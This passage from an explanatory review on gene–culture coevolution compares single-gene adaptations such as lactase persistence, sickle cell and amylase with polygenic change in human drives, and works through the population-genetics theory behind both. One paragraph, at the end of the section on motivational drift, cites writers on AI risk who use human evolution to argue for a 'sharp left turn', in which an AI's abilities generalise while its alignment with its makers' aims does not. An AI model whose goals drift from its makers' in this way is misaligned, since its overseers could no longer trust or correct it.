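# Which human traits gene–culture coevolution changed: metabolism and immunity compared with cognition and motivation

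## What gene–culture coevolution is and what is being asked of it

Gene–culture coevolution is the process in which socially learned practices alter selection on genes, and genes alter what people learn. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) traces the mathematical study of culture as a form of inheritance to two models that the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published in 1973. Researchers have since applied the idea to traits as different as milk digestion and large-scale cooperation.

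The best-documented cases of gene–culture coevolution concern digestion, disease resistance and skin colour, and hardly ever what people want or value. After people in Europe, Africa and the Middle East took up dairying, gene variants that let adults digest milk sugar became common among them. Geneticists have not found a gene for wanting children that has spread in the same way, although contraception ought to matter at least as much to natural selection as dairying did. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, so the number of births depends much more on whether they want any.

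That could be because selection on motives really was weak, or because the methods are less able to detect it. Dairying is thousands of years old, while effective contraception has been common for only a few generations. A variant with a large effect on one enzyme is also far easier to find than thousands of variants that each slightly affect a preference.

### Terms

Culture here means socially learned information, as it does in *Gene-culture coevolution in the age of genomics* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2010). Examples include a recipe for bread and a belief about the right number of children. People learn such things from friends, teachers and strangers as well as from parents, so a practice can spread through a population within one lifetime. Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, argue that culture is a second system of inheritance, whose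 rules of transmission interact with the genetic ones, and not just a peculiar part of the human environment.

An allele is one of the alternative versions of a stretch of DNA. For example, the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has a common A allele and an S allele that can deform red blood cells.

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional reproductive advantage per generation that a copy of an allele gives its carrier. If s is 0.01, the ratio of that allele to its alternative grows by 1% each generation. Real values tend to be about this size. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived over the past 18,000 years and found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection. The median s was 0.86%, and the largest was around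 4%. This is relevant to the contraception puzzle because even with an s of 4%, an allele that accounts for 10% of copies would account for only about 11% three generations later.

Directional selection pushes an allele's frequency or a trait's average steadily in one direction. Akbari and colleagues tested for alleles that kept becoming more common for thousands of years across regions. Stabilising selection holds a trait near an optimum, and it can be strong even when the average doesn't change.

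Hundreds or thousands of alleles each have a small effect on a polygenic trait such as height. Most human variation is polygenic, according to *Detecting past and ongoing natural selection among ethnically Tibetan women*, and adaptation in such traits tends to change the frequencies of many alleles slightly rather than the frequency of one allele a lot.

A drive is an inherited disposition to want or avoid something, such as hunger or the pull a parent feels towards a crying baby. Drives are different from goals. A couple whose goal is to have exactly two children have learned much of that wish from the people around them, even if older drives contribute to it.

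### From a practice to an allele

Fogarty and Otto use the sickle-cell allele, the S allele of haemoglobin, to show how a cultural practice can change an allele's frequency by changing who has surviving children. When farmers took up slash-and-burn cultivation, the cleared ground collected standing water, which brought people into closer contact with the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A person with one S copy has some resistance to malaria, though a person with two copies is prone to anaemia. Once malaria became a greater danger, people with a single copy had more surviving children relative to everyone else, and the S allele became more common.

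The middle step is essential. A practice can transform daily life without changing allele frequencies by this route, as long as people with different alleles still have equally many surviving children. It can even change the birth rate without genetic effect, if it changes births in the same proportion for everyone. *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* is a good study that leaves much of the chain untested. It looks at the border between French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland, where two cultures share one physical environment, so it is possible to isolate the influence of culture on decisions about health and fertility. But the study does not directly consider genetic fitness, and without that step an effect on births does not show which alleles gained.

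Culture can also weaken selection. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* reviews cases in which socially learned behaviour relaxes, intensifies or creates selection. In humans, culture may now relax selection more than it intensifies or creates it. Waring and Wood, whose theory appears in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, argue that cultural systems adapt so fast that they routinely pre-empt genetic adaptation, as with eyeglasses and caesarean sections. By the same reasoning, a society with too few births might respond with child benefits or a religion that prizes large families, neither of which would require genetic change.

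Genes also influence culture, though this is easier to picture in small matters than in large ones. Fogarty and Otto mention variants of the gene OR6A2 that make coriander taste of soap. People with those variants are presumably less likely to pick up the habit of cooking with it.

### What counts as a well-documented case

A convincing case for gene–culture coevolution needs an identified allele, a known effect of that allele on the body, evidence of selection, and a match in time and place with a cultural practice. Many claims have little beyond the evidence of selection. Richerson and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the effects of most alleles under selection in the past 10,000 years were unknown.

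The evidence has improved since then. Akbari and colleagues report that 62% of their strongly supported variants have an independent association with some trait in UK Biobank, a large store of British volunteers' health and genetic data. They caution that an association does not by itself explain why a variant was selected, because the variant they detect may only lie close to the one that selection favoured, one allele can affect several traits, and the trait measured today may not have existed in the societies where selection acted. The last problem clearly applies to traits such as years of schooling.

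Evidence of selection can also be wrong. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* describes the case of the FADS genes, which help the body process fatty acids. Geneticists studying the DNA of living people had reported strong selection on these genes on several continents, but ancient DNA then showed that the signal in Native Americans was largely an artefact.

Dates rule out some plausible links between cultural and genetic changes. Akbari and colleagues found that a major risk allele for coeliac disease, a reaction to the gluten in wheat, rose from almost nothing to about 20% within the past 4,000 years, long after farming had reached Europe. They conclude that whatever exposure to disease drove the rise was not only or largely a product of early agriculture. Comparing places is also a useful check. In West Africa, neighbouring peoples who farm differently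 from the yam growers do not show the same increase in the sickle-cell allele.

These criteria work best where a single allele has a large effect on a body part that biologists understand. If the desire for children depended on thousands of alleles and selection had strengthened it noticeably, no single allele would stand out as the cause, and the change would never enter a list of documented cases. The short list of documented changes in motives is therefore weak evidence that motives stayed the same. To study polygenic traits, researchers have to add up many small effects, and the small errors add up too.

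### How the definition changes the count

Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *Not by Selection Alone*, offer another explanation for why the evidence looks thin. They argue that researchers have been unclear about what gene–culture coevolution includes, and so have left out work that belongs to it. What they call the narrow definition covers cases in which culture changes natural selection on genes. Their broad definition adds the effects of culture on migration and on genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies that is strongest in small populations.

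Their main reason is that selection accounts for little of the genetic change in recent human history. They cite Simon and Coop's analysis of European DNA from roughly the past 5,000 years, in which migration and drift explain virtually all the shifts in allele frequency. They also cite an earlier version of the study by Akbari and colleagues, which attributed about 2.35% of the observed changes to directional selection. If culture shaped who migrated and who married whom, a theory confined to selection leaves out most of culture's effect on the genome.

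The kula ring is their most detailed example. On islands off eastern Papua New Guinea, people pass shell necklaces and armbands around a circle of trading partners, and men traditionally made most of the voyages. One genetic study found that Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, differ less across the participating islands than DNA that passes through mothers, a pattern that travelling men would produce. A later study of 192 people found more shared ancestry among kula islands than among islands outside the ring, but it dated the connections to thousands of years ago, before any archaeological trace of the kula. The exchange network may therefore have both created kinship ties and arisen partly from older ones.

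The broad definition includes many more cases, such as genetic differences that follow language boundaries, customs about whether a wife or a husband moves at marriage, and rules that confine marriage to a caste or a set of kin. Kasser and colleagues quote Boyd and Richerson's remark that "very few cases of gene‐culture coevolution have been worked out in detail", and they accept that it holds even with these extra cases.

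The longer list of cases does not answer the puzzle about milk and contraception. The kula, for example, changed who is related to whom, but nobody suggests that it changed what the islanders' bodies can do or what they want. Most of the additional cases are similar, so they strengthen the evidence that culture affects genomes but add little to the evidence about which traits it altered.

A stricter definition of coevolution would shorten the list. In ecology, the term usually means that each side changes in response to the other. Kasser and colleagues observe that researchers who study genes and culture have tended to relax this requirement and accept influence in one direction, provided that it is causal. This condition excludes genes and cultural traits that merely spread together. A language and a set of alleles, for example, can both pass from parents to children and spread across a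 continent together without either affecting the other, and the resulting map would look much like a map of coevolution.

Even the standard example, milk digestion, is not fully explained. Kasser and colleagues point out that selection for it does not seem to follow how much milk populations used, and that some peoples reduced the lactose by making yogurt instead.

### Four groups of trait

The traits in dispute fall into four groups: metabolism and immunity (what the body can digest, detoxify and resist), appearance (skin, hair and eye colour), cognitive ability (how well people learn, remember and reason), and motivation (what people seek and avoid, including food, sex, status and the care of children). Skin colour is a frequent example in this literature. *The genetic architecture of human skin pigmentation* describes how clothing, shelter and diets rich in vitamin D could weaken or strengthen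 sunlight's effect on selection.

Selection could change ability and motivation separately, though discussions of human evolution often group them under "the brain" or "behaviour". It could make people better at planning without changing their reasons for planning, or make them keener on children without improving their memory. Akbari and colleagues report a rise over time in combinations of alleles that predict cognitive performance today. Even if that finding holds up, it concerns ability and isn't evidence that what people want has changed.

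Some traits belong to more than one category. Alleles that alter how the body breaks down alcohol can lower the risk of alcoholism, so a change in metabolism can change behaviour without necessarily changing any drive. A tendency to copy the majority is partly a way of learning and partly a wish to fit in.

It is also harder to tell whether relatives resemble one another for genetic reasons in ability and motivation than in digestion. Parents can teach a child to read or to expect a large family, but they cannot teach a child to produce the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar. A resemblance that looks genetic may therefore come from teaching. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman considered this problem from the start. According to Fogarty and colleagues, public claims that genes determine intelligence prompted Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's work, and one of the 1973 models tracked genes and parental teaching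 together to see how each affects the resemblance between relatives.

### Two senses of motivational drift

Motivational drift is the growing gap between what human drives lead people to do and what would raise their genetic fitness. The phrase can suggest that the drives themselves have changed, which is possible. Selection or chance may have altered the alleles behind a drive, so that people today are born with dispositions somewhat different from their ancestors'.

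The gap can also grow while the drives stay the same. With reliable contraception, sexual desire leads to fewer births than it once did, without any genetic change. Learned goals can widen the gap further, as when people come to admire small families.

The two senses call for different evidence. If drives changed, the alleles that influence them should have shifted, however hard those shifts are to detect. If only the surroundings changed, there may be no genetic trace, and a fall in the birth rate is not evidence about inherited motives. A change in surroundings can also lead to a change in drives. When a new environment opens the gap, people whose drives still lead them to have children leave more descendants, and over many generations the drives change in a way that narrows the gap. The hardest part of the question is whether this has happened in humans.

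The answer matters to some writers on AI risk because they compare the training of an AI system with human evolution. They argue that selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on genes directly and through relatives) but produced people who pursue other things, and that culture then separated those pursuits from reproduction. The comparison supports, among other arguments, the hypothesis of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far but its alignment with its makers' aims does not. How much support it gives depends partly on whether selection had the time and the means to correct human motives after culture had separated them from reproduction.

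## Theory: how selection changes traits built by one gene and by thousands

Selection can change a trait through a selective sweep, in which one strongly favoured allele goes from rare to common, or through polygenic adaptation, in which many alleles shift slightly in frequency and their small effects add up. Pritchard (2023), in *An Owner's Guide to the Human Genome*, describes these as the extremes of a spectrum, with real adaptation often a mixture of both. If human motives changed at all, they would mostly have to change through polygenic adaptation.

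### One allele

For a single allele the arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the number of copies of the allele divided by the number of copies of its alternative. An allele that accounts for 5% of copies has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Selection multiplies the odds by 1 + s each generation, so their logarithm rises by about s:

ln(p / (1 − p)) after t generations ≈ its starting value + s × t

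Here p is the allele's share of all copies of the gene. In lecture notes on population genetics, Barton (2016) plots an allele's frequency over time on this scale as a straight line with slope s.

On an ordinary scale, the same history is an S-shaped curve, and the early part takes longest. An allele with an s of 1% that starts as one copy in 100,000 takes about 1,150 generations, or more than 30,000 years, to become common. The rise from 10% to 90% takes fewer than 450 generations.

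Chance matters most while an allele is rare. Pritchard simulated 1,000 new mutations that raised fitness by 1% in people with two copies and by 0.5% in people with one. Only 11 spread to the whole population, and most of the others vanished quickly. So selection can respond to a new cultural practice much sooner if a useful allele is already fairly common when the practice begins.

### Thousands of alleles

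For a polygenic trait, geneticists usually follow the average and not the alleles. The standard tool is the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for everyone in their generation. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from the summed effects of alleles. If h² is zero, selection does not change the next generation's average, even when S is large.

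LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives an example from maize. In 1897 plant breeders in Illinois had a crop that averaged 4.78% oil. They bred from 24 plants that averaged 5.2%, and the offspring averaged 5.1%. S was therefore 0.42 and R was 0.32, which implies a heritability of about 0.76. The breeders and their successors continued to select for high oil content, and by 2004 the average had reached 22.1%, far beyond the range of the original crop.

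The same equation can also be written as R = V_A × β. V_A is the additive genetic variance, the variation due to the summed effects of alleles, and β is the fitness gradient, the change in relative fitness per unit of the trait.

Barton shows that if each allele's effect is small, the speed at which a trait's average approaches its best value depends on the total genetic variance and the strength of selection, and hardly at all on the genetic details. A polygenic trait can therefore change as fast as a simpler one, but with smaller changes in the frequency of each allele. In a hypothetical example about height, Pritchard calculates that an average shift of only 10% in the frequency of each "tall" allele would make a population 20 cm taller, without any of those alleles having to replace its alternative.

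### Both routes over 10,000 years

Ten thousand years is about 357 human generations of 28 years. If an allele starts at a frequency of 5% and has a selection coefficient (s) of 1%, the natural logarithm of its odds rises by 3.57 over that time, from −2.94 to 0.63, which corresponds to a frequency of about 65%. A geneticist comparing ancient with modern DNA would almost certainly detect a change that large.

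Suppose that 1,000 places in the genome influence a trait, and that the trait-raising allele at each place starts at a frequency of 50%. Each copy adds 0.02 standard deviations to the trait, and each allele has a selection coefficient (s) of 0.01%. Over 357 generations, selection raises each allele's log odds from 0 to 0.036, and its frequency from 50% to about 50.9%.

The trait has changed much more than that. Each person has two copies of the DNA at each place, so the trait's average has risen by 1,000 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.0089, or about 0.36 of its standard deviation. These alleles account for only a fifth of the trait's variation, so people differ less in their genetic score (the sum of their alleles weighted by effect) than in the trait itself. The average score has risen by about 0.8 of the score's own standard deviation, and nearly four people in five now have a score above the old average.

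The breeder's equation gives the same result. If a copy that adds 0.02 standard deviations brings a reproductive advantage of 0.01%, a full standard deviation brings an advantage of 0.5%. Where people have two children on average, someone one standard deviation above the mean would have 2.01. The selection differential, S, is then 0.005 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.2, the response is 0.001 standard deviations per generation, or 0.36 after 357 generations. Nobody living through this change would notice it, and a survey of a few thousand families would be too small to detect it.

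Testing the alleles one at a time would not reveal it either. Even in the largest study of its kind, by Akbari and colleagues, the standard error of s for a common variant is about 0.17%, which is 17 times the value in this example. Chance would also change each allele's frequency much more than selection would. In a population that stayed at 10,000 people, an allele that began at 50% would typically drift by nearly 7 percentage points in 357 generations, while selection would raise it by only 0.9 points. Nearly half of the favoured alleles would end up less common than they began.

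Drift makes some alleles more common and others less common, so its effects mostly cancel in a score that adds the alleles together. In the same population of 10,000, drift would typically change the average score by about 0.2 of its standard deviation, while selection would change it by 0.8. Using a fuller model, Stephan and John (2020) similarly conclude in *Polygenic Adaptation in a Population of Finite Size* that the trait's average can approach a new optimum quickly and smoothly even though the changes in individual alleles depend heavily on drift.

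A polygenic trait can therefore change a lot even when the frequency of each allele shifts too little to detect. Researchers can detect the change by adding up these small shifts, but only if they know which allele at each position in the genome raises the trait.

The example assumes that higher values of the trait were an advantage for the whole 10,000 years, which may overstate the effect of selection.

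### Why behavioural traits are so polygenic

O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*, estimated the effective number of variants that influence a trait, which gives more weight to variants that explain more of its heritability. A simple count of all variants with any effect would be misleading, because a trait may have thousands of tiny influences and still owe most of its variation to a few large ones. If four variants each explain a sixth of a trait's heritability and 96 others share the remaining third, the simple count is 100 but the effective number is about 9.

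They estimated it for 33 traits and diseases, using data from about 361,000 people per trait on average. Some of their results for common variants, converted from logarithms and rounded, are:

| Trait | Effective number of variants |
| --- | --- |
| Number of children | 32,000 |
| Schizophrenia | 14,000 |
| Smoking | 13,000 |
| College education | 12,000 |
| Neuroticism | 10,000 |
| Height | 3,600 |
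| Rheumatoid arthritis | 1,100 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 700 |
| Sunburn | 100 |
| Red hair | 10 |

The maximum on this measure is about 49,000, so the number of children a person has is nearly as polygenic as a trait can be. The gap between behaviour and immunity is probably even wider than the table shows, because O'Connor and colleagues left out a region of the genome with unusually large effects on immune traits, which made those traits look more polygenic than they are.

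One explanation for such high numbers is that brains are complicated, and almost any gene active in them slightly affects behaviour. O'Connor and colleagues argue that selection is also a major cause, through a process they call flattening. A mutation that greatly alters an important gene usually does harm, so selection keeps it rare. The common variants that remain have small effects and are spread across the genome, many in or near genes that matter little to the trait.

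O'Connor and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing common variants with less common ones. Selection has had less effect on the less common variants, many of which are young, so it should have spread heritability less evenly among them. They found that heritability was about four times less evenly spread among variants with frequencies of 0.5% to 5% than among those above 5%. They knew of no explanation for this other than selection against harmful mutations. *Widespread signatures of natural selection across human complex traits and functional genomic categories* reports signs of the same kind of selection in a wide range of traits.

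It is less certain why behavioural traits are the most polygenic in the table. Selection against large changes may be particularly strong in the brain, but O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may just have more complicated biology. The number of children a person has also depends on many other traits, including health, fertility, personality and education, so some of the genes that affect each of those would affect it too.

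On either explanation, we are unlikely to find a common allele with a large effect on a motive. Mutations with large effects may well occur in the genes that matter most to motivation, but selection would usually have kept them rare.

### When the best value moves

Selection rarely acts constantly in one direction, though this is convenient to assume. Many traits are under stabilising selection around an intermediate optimum. Hayward and Sella (2022), in *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment*, work out what happens when this optimum suddenly moves, as it might after a change in diet or marriage customs.

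The average at first moves quickly and then slows down. If D is the distance that remains between the population's average and the new optimum, and Λ (lambda) is the size of the original shift, then after t generations

D = Λ × exp(−V_A × t / V_S)

V_S describes how wide the range of tolerable values is, so a large V_S means weak selection. If V_A is a fiftieth of V_S, the gap halves about every 35 generations, or roughly every thousand years. It shrinks by only about 6% in three generations, but has practically disappeared after 10,000 years.

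While the average is moving toward the optimum, an allele's advantage is proportional to its effect on the trait multiplied by the remaining distance. The advantage is therefore greatest right after the shift and fades as the population adapts. By the time the average is close to the optimum, the alleles that helped are only slightly more common than they would otherwise have been. Some of them later replace their alternatives, but this can happen long after the trait has adapted, because it takes on the order of 2N generations, where N is the size of the population. For 10,000 people, that is 20,000 generations, or more than half a million years.

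An allele with a large effect can also overshoot the optimum. Once the remaining distance is less than half the allele's effect, a typical carrier ends up further from the optimum than people without the allele. Selection then turns against the allele and will usually eliminate it unless it has already reached a frequency of about 50%. *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response versus few large effect changes?* (Milligan, Hayward and Sella, 2025) describes how this allele competes with many small-effect alleles to close the gap. If the trait has plenty of small-effect variation, the small alleles close it first and the large one disappears.

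For human height, Milligan and colleagues estimate that the optimum would have to move by more than 30 standard deviations, or roughly two metres, before alleles with large effects could make a lasting contribution. Such alleles do better when a trait has little existing variation, when few mutations can affect it and when the shift is big. They also need to have few effects on other traits. Milligan and colleagues cite the ability to digest milk in adulthood as one example of large-effect adaptation. Different populations acquired this ability through separate mutations near the same gene. The researchers would expect such repetition where only a few places in the genome can produce the change without harmful side effects.

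This theory predicts much of the contrast between milk digestion and motivation even if selection acted on both. A new food can give a large advantage to a variant that changes one enzyme, and the variant then sweeps through the population. If selection began to favor a different level of parental devotion or ambition, it would probably shift the frequencies of thousands of alleles slightly.

### A learned preference and a gene for hair

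The equations so far take selection as given. A gene–culture model tracks the allele together with the practice that causes the selection. One published example concerns EDAR, a gene with a variant that thickens hair and also affects the skin, teeth and sweat glands. Selection strongly favoured this variant in East Asia, and one possible reason is that people there learned to prefer partners with thick hair.

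In the model, people either have no preference about hair (h) or prefer it thick (H). The gene has two alleles, A1 for thin hair and A2 for thick. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so there are three genotypes. With two preferences, that makes six combinations, such as a thin-haired person who prefers thick hair. The model tracks the frequency of all six.

People without the preference choose partners at random. People with it are 1 + α times as likely to choose a partner with two copies of A2 as a partner with none. A partner with one copy gets part of this increase, depending on how thick one copy makes the hair.

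Children then inherit alleles by the ordinary rules of genetics and acquire a preference by a cultural rule, which sets the proportion of children who become h when both parents, only the mother, only the father or neither parent is h. Six kinds of mother and six kinds of father make 36 kinds of couple. The frequency of each of the six kinds of person in the next generation is found by multiplying each couple's frequency by the proportion of its children who are of that kind, allowing for any differences in survival, and adding up the results. Repeating the calculation shows whether the arrival of the preference could explain the rise of A2.

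The strength of selection depends on how common the cultural preference is. Suppose that women choose their mates, that all women have equally many children, and that A2 accounts for 10% of copies of the gene. Suppose also that α is 0.2 for men with two copies of A2, and that men with one copy get half that boost. If every woman prefers thick hair, A2 accounts for about 10.9% of copies among the fathers and 10.4% among the children, which amounts to an s of about 5%. If only one woman in ten has the preference, s is about 0.5%.

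So s grows as the preference spreads, and a preference can spread through a population much faster than a mutation can. This is one reason gene–culture models often predict faster genetic change than models with a constant environment. But a preference can also disappear, and then this source of selection stops, leaving A2 at whatever frequency it has reached.

The model has to track combinations of preference and allele because the two become correlated. Women who prefer thick hair have thick-haired partners more often, so if daughters learn the preference from their mothers, the preference and A2 tend to occur in the same families.

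The model shows that a learned preference could be enough to spread the allele, but it is not evidence that people in East Asia had such a preference. The allele may have spread because of its effect on sweat glands or teeth. In the model, people learn the new preference and only their hair evolves, so a motive can cause genetic change without changing genetically itself.

### What selection would need to correct a drive

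To correct a drive, selection would have to change it so that the resulting behaviour raises genetic fitness again. Under the equation R = V_A × β, this requires both additive genetic variance in the drive (V_A) and a selection gradient on it (β), because the response to selection (R) is zero if either is zero.

Selection can change a drive only if people differ genetically in it. If everyone had the same alleles for tenderness towards babies, people with the largest families would pass on the same alleles for tenderness as everyone else. A highly polygenic drive can still vary enough for selection to act on, because thousands of small genetic differences can produce as much variance as a few large ones. But variation in behaviour is not enough, because genetic differences in the number of children people have could come largely from differences in health or fertility. Selection for more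 children would then mostly change health or fertility.

Selection must also push the drive in the same direction for many generations. In the example with 1,000 alleles, the trait rises by 0.36 standard deviations if higher values are always an advantage. If they are an advantage in 60% of generations and an equal disadvantage in the other 40%, it rises by only about 0.07. Such reversals happen in nature. According to LibreTexts, selection on the medium ground finch, one of Darwin's finches, changed direction several times during decades of measurements on Daphne Major. Hayward and Sella also think that natural populations rarely face long, continuous selection in one direction.

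Selection on human motives may be especially likely to reverse direction, because customs affect whether ambition or sexual jealousy leads to more children, and customs can change within a century. Contraception is too new for selection to have changed motives much in response. Even if selection for wanting children were 20 times as strong as in the example, three generations would raise the average by only 0.06 standard deviations.

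Side effects also constrain selection. Most alleles that influence behaviour also influence other traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. An allele that made people more attached to their children might also make them more anxious, and the harm from the anxiety could outweigh the benefit. Koch and Sunyaev (2021), in *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, point to growing evidence that selection against the variants behind a trait is partly due to their effects on other traits. The problem is worst for alleles with large effects. Milligan and colleagues conclude that such an allele can take over only if it strongly affects the trait in question and has very little effect on anything else. Alleles with small effects are less constrained, because selection can use many of them and each needs to change only slightly in frequency. Pleiotropy is therefore another reason to expect any correction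 of a drive to be polygenic.

The last requirement is that nothing else supplies the same benefit more easily. In the model with a moving optimum, anything that shortens the remaining distance to the optimum weakens selection on an allele. When people moved into cold regions, for example, clothing and fire kept them warm and so reduced the advantage of alleles for tolerating cold.

Similarly, selection can leave a drive mostly unchanged when another trait responds more easily. When contraception separates sex from births, alleles that make people want children will spread, but so will alleles that make them careless with contraception. If carelessness varies more genetically and is as closely linked to births, it will change faster, and the wish for children may change little. Culture can remove the reproductive advantage of wanting children altogether. Where custom leads nearly everyone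 to have four children, a stronger wish for children doesn't lead to larger families.

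## Single-gene case studies: food and alcohol

The usual single-gene examples of gene–culture coevolution from the past 12,000 years involve milk, starch, plant fats and alcohol. Alcohol is the most useful for studying motivation, because the alleles that affect its breakdown also affect how much people drink.

### Lactase and its switch

Human infants make lactase, an enzyme in the small intestine that splits lactose (milk sugar) into two simpler sugars the body can absorb. In most people, production falls sharply after early childhood. Undigested lactose then reaches the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing bloating, pain and diarrhoea. People who keep making lactase as adults have lactase persistence. *Unlocking Ethiopia’s genomic landscape and its global significance* puts their share of the world's population at nearly 35%.

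The variants behind lactase persistence alter a switch that controls the lactase gene, LCT, rather than the enzyme itself. The switch is about 14,000 DNA letters away from LCT, inside the neighbouring gene MCM6. In the main European variant, a T replaces a C, which stops LCT from shutting down after weaning as it usually does, and one copy is enough. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* lists four other variants near the same spot, one in Arab populations and three in African ones. All five lie within about 100 letters of each other.

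*Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues, 2025) reports strong signs of selection on both the European variant and one of the African variants, which arose independently. Several mutations in one short stretch of DNA became common among peoples who kept milk animals, and it would be a strange coincidence if this had nothing to do with milk.

Ancient DNA gives fairly consistent estimates of how strong selection was in Europe and western Asia. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2022) fitted a curve of constant selection to DNA from 1,770 ancient people and estimated s at 1.1% to 1.7%. Its regional estimates are much less precise, such as 1% to 6.3% for the British Isles, because only 98 of the 3,057 copies were the persistence allele. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy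 of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease, Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and estimated 1.94%.

DNA from living people is less informative about this history. When Irving-Pease and colleagues applied their method to living Europeans alone, they found no statistically significant sweeps at LCT or anywhere else. They think mixing between ancestral populations has hidden much of the evidence.

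Data from living people can, however, show whether the allele still brings an advantage. Evershed and colleagues looked for effects on family size among about 337,000 unrelated people in UK Biobank. Their results are consistent with an increase of at most about 0.01 standard deviations per copy, or roughly a hundredth of a child. In families of two children that would be an advantage of about 0.5%, well below the estimates for ancient populations, and the true figure may be zero.

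### Milk came thousands of years before the allele

The familiar account is that people began to drink milk, those who could digest it were better nourished, and the allele and the practice then made each other more common. Evershed and colleagues tested this with 6,899 animal fat residues from pottery at 554 archaeological sites. They used the carbon in the residues to tell milk fat from body fat, which let them map milk use across Europe over 9,000 years.

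Milk use was already widespread among Europe's first farmers, nearly all of whom lacked the allele. The earliest known person with it lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the allele did not become reasonably common until about 2000 BC.

This delay is weaker evidence against the familiar account than it looks. If the allele had a frequency of 0.1% when dairying began, a selection coefficient of 1.94% would take about 240 generations, or 6,800 years, to raise it to 10%.

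The mismatch between milk use and selection is harder to explain away. Evershed and colleagues built a model in which selection was stronger where and when more of the pottery held milk fat. It predicted the allele's history no better than a model in which selection was the same everywhere. Their simulations indicated that the method would have detected a link if one existed. One possible weakness is that milk fat in a pot is not a direct measure of lactose in the diet because, as *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* describes, making yogurt or cheese removes much of the sugar.

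The allele also makes little difference to whether people drink milk today. In UK Biobank, 92% of people without lactase persistence mainly use cow's milk, compared with 93% of people who have it. In China, where few adults have the allele, milk consumption has grown more than 25-fold in five decades. So if the allele was once a great advantage, it was probably not because people without it avoided milk.

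### Famine, disease or calories

Evershed and colleagues suggest that people without the allele drank milk anyway, which was usually harmless but sometimes fatal. In a famine, people who had run out of other food would turn to fresh milk, and diarrhoea that is a nuisance to a healthy adult can kill someone who is severely malnourished. Infection could have had a similar effect even outside famines. Gut infections became more common as settlements grew and people lived close to animals, and diarrhoea from lactose would have worsened the fluid loss.

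To test these ideas, they used population swings as a stand-in for famine and settlement density as a stand-in for disease. The observed allele frequencies were 689 times more probable if selection varied with population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with settlement density.

These ratios favour the new hypotheses over constant selection, but they do not show that drinking milk killed people. Sunlight also fit the data better than constant selection, which is consistent with an older hypothesis that milk made up for a shortage of vitamin D in the north. But sunlight varies with latitude, so this result may only reflect where the allele began and how people migrated.

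Curtis (2023) replies in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection* that researchers have concentrated on the symptoms of lactose intolerance and overlooked calories. Most people without the allele can drink milk comfortably, but they get little energy from its sugar. A litre of cow's milk contains about 297 kilocalories of fat, 212 of lactose and 128 of protein. Curtis leaves out the protein and concludes that lactase persistence yields up to 70% more energy. Including the protein lowers the gain to 50%, and it could be half that if gut bacteria turn some of the lactose into nutrients the body absorbs. Even a 25% gain would matter to a starving person, so the evidence on famine fits this explanation too.

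Selection may have acted on a variant near the lactase persistence allele. Irving-Pease and colleagues found that many variants around LCT began to spread before the persistence allele did. One of them, which affects how the body uses energy, began to rise about 12,000 years ago, and other researchers have proposed that it is an old adaptation to famine. People with one of the two alleles usually have the other too. Irving-Pease and colleagues think this could explain why the spread of the persistence allele seemed linked to famine in the analysis by Evershed and colleagues.

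South Asia is a useful comparison because it produces more milk than any other region. Kerdoncuff and colleagues studied about 8,000 present-day and ancient genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. In most of the region, the frequency of the lactase persistence allele depends almost entirely on how much ancestry people have from the Eurasian steppe herders who brought it, so selection isn't needed to explain it. The exceptions are the Toda of southern India and the Gujjar of Pakistan, the only two herding peoples in the data. The allele's frequency is 61% among the Toda and 67.5% among the Gujjar, far higher than their ancestry predicts. The data include only about 20 people from each group, but the two groups live far apart and both depend on milk.

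Dependence on milk does not always make a population lactose tolerant. Callaway (2022) notes in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* that dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, although lactose tolerance has never been common there.

Selection on or very near the lactase switch is about as well established as anything in recent human evolution. Milk is still the best explanation for the repeated mutations in herding peoples, since lactase has no other obvious use in adults. It is still unclear why milk drinkers with the allele had more surviving children, and why this happened in some dairying societies and not in others.

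### Starch and the amylase genes

The genes for amylase, an enzyme that breaks starch into sugars, vary in number as well as in sequence. AMY1 is active in the salivary glands, and AMY2A and AMY2B in the pancreas. Other great apes inherit one copy of each gene from each parent. People have between 2 and 20 copies of AMY1 in total, and those with more copies tend to have more amylase in their saliva.

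In 2007 Perry and colleagues compared seven populations and found more copies of the amylase gene AMY1 in those with starchy diets. The gene became a popular example of adaptation to farming, but for years geneticists could not find evidence of recent selection. Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus*. The usual tests look for a favoured allele that has carried its neighbouring DNA with it. AMY1 gains or loses copies about 10,000 times as often as a typical DNA letter mutates, so the same number of copies arises repeatedly beside different DNA.

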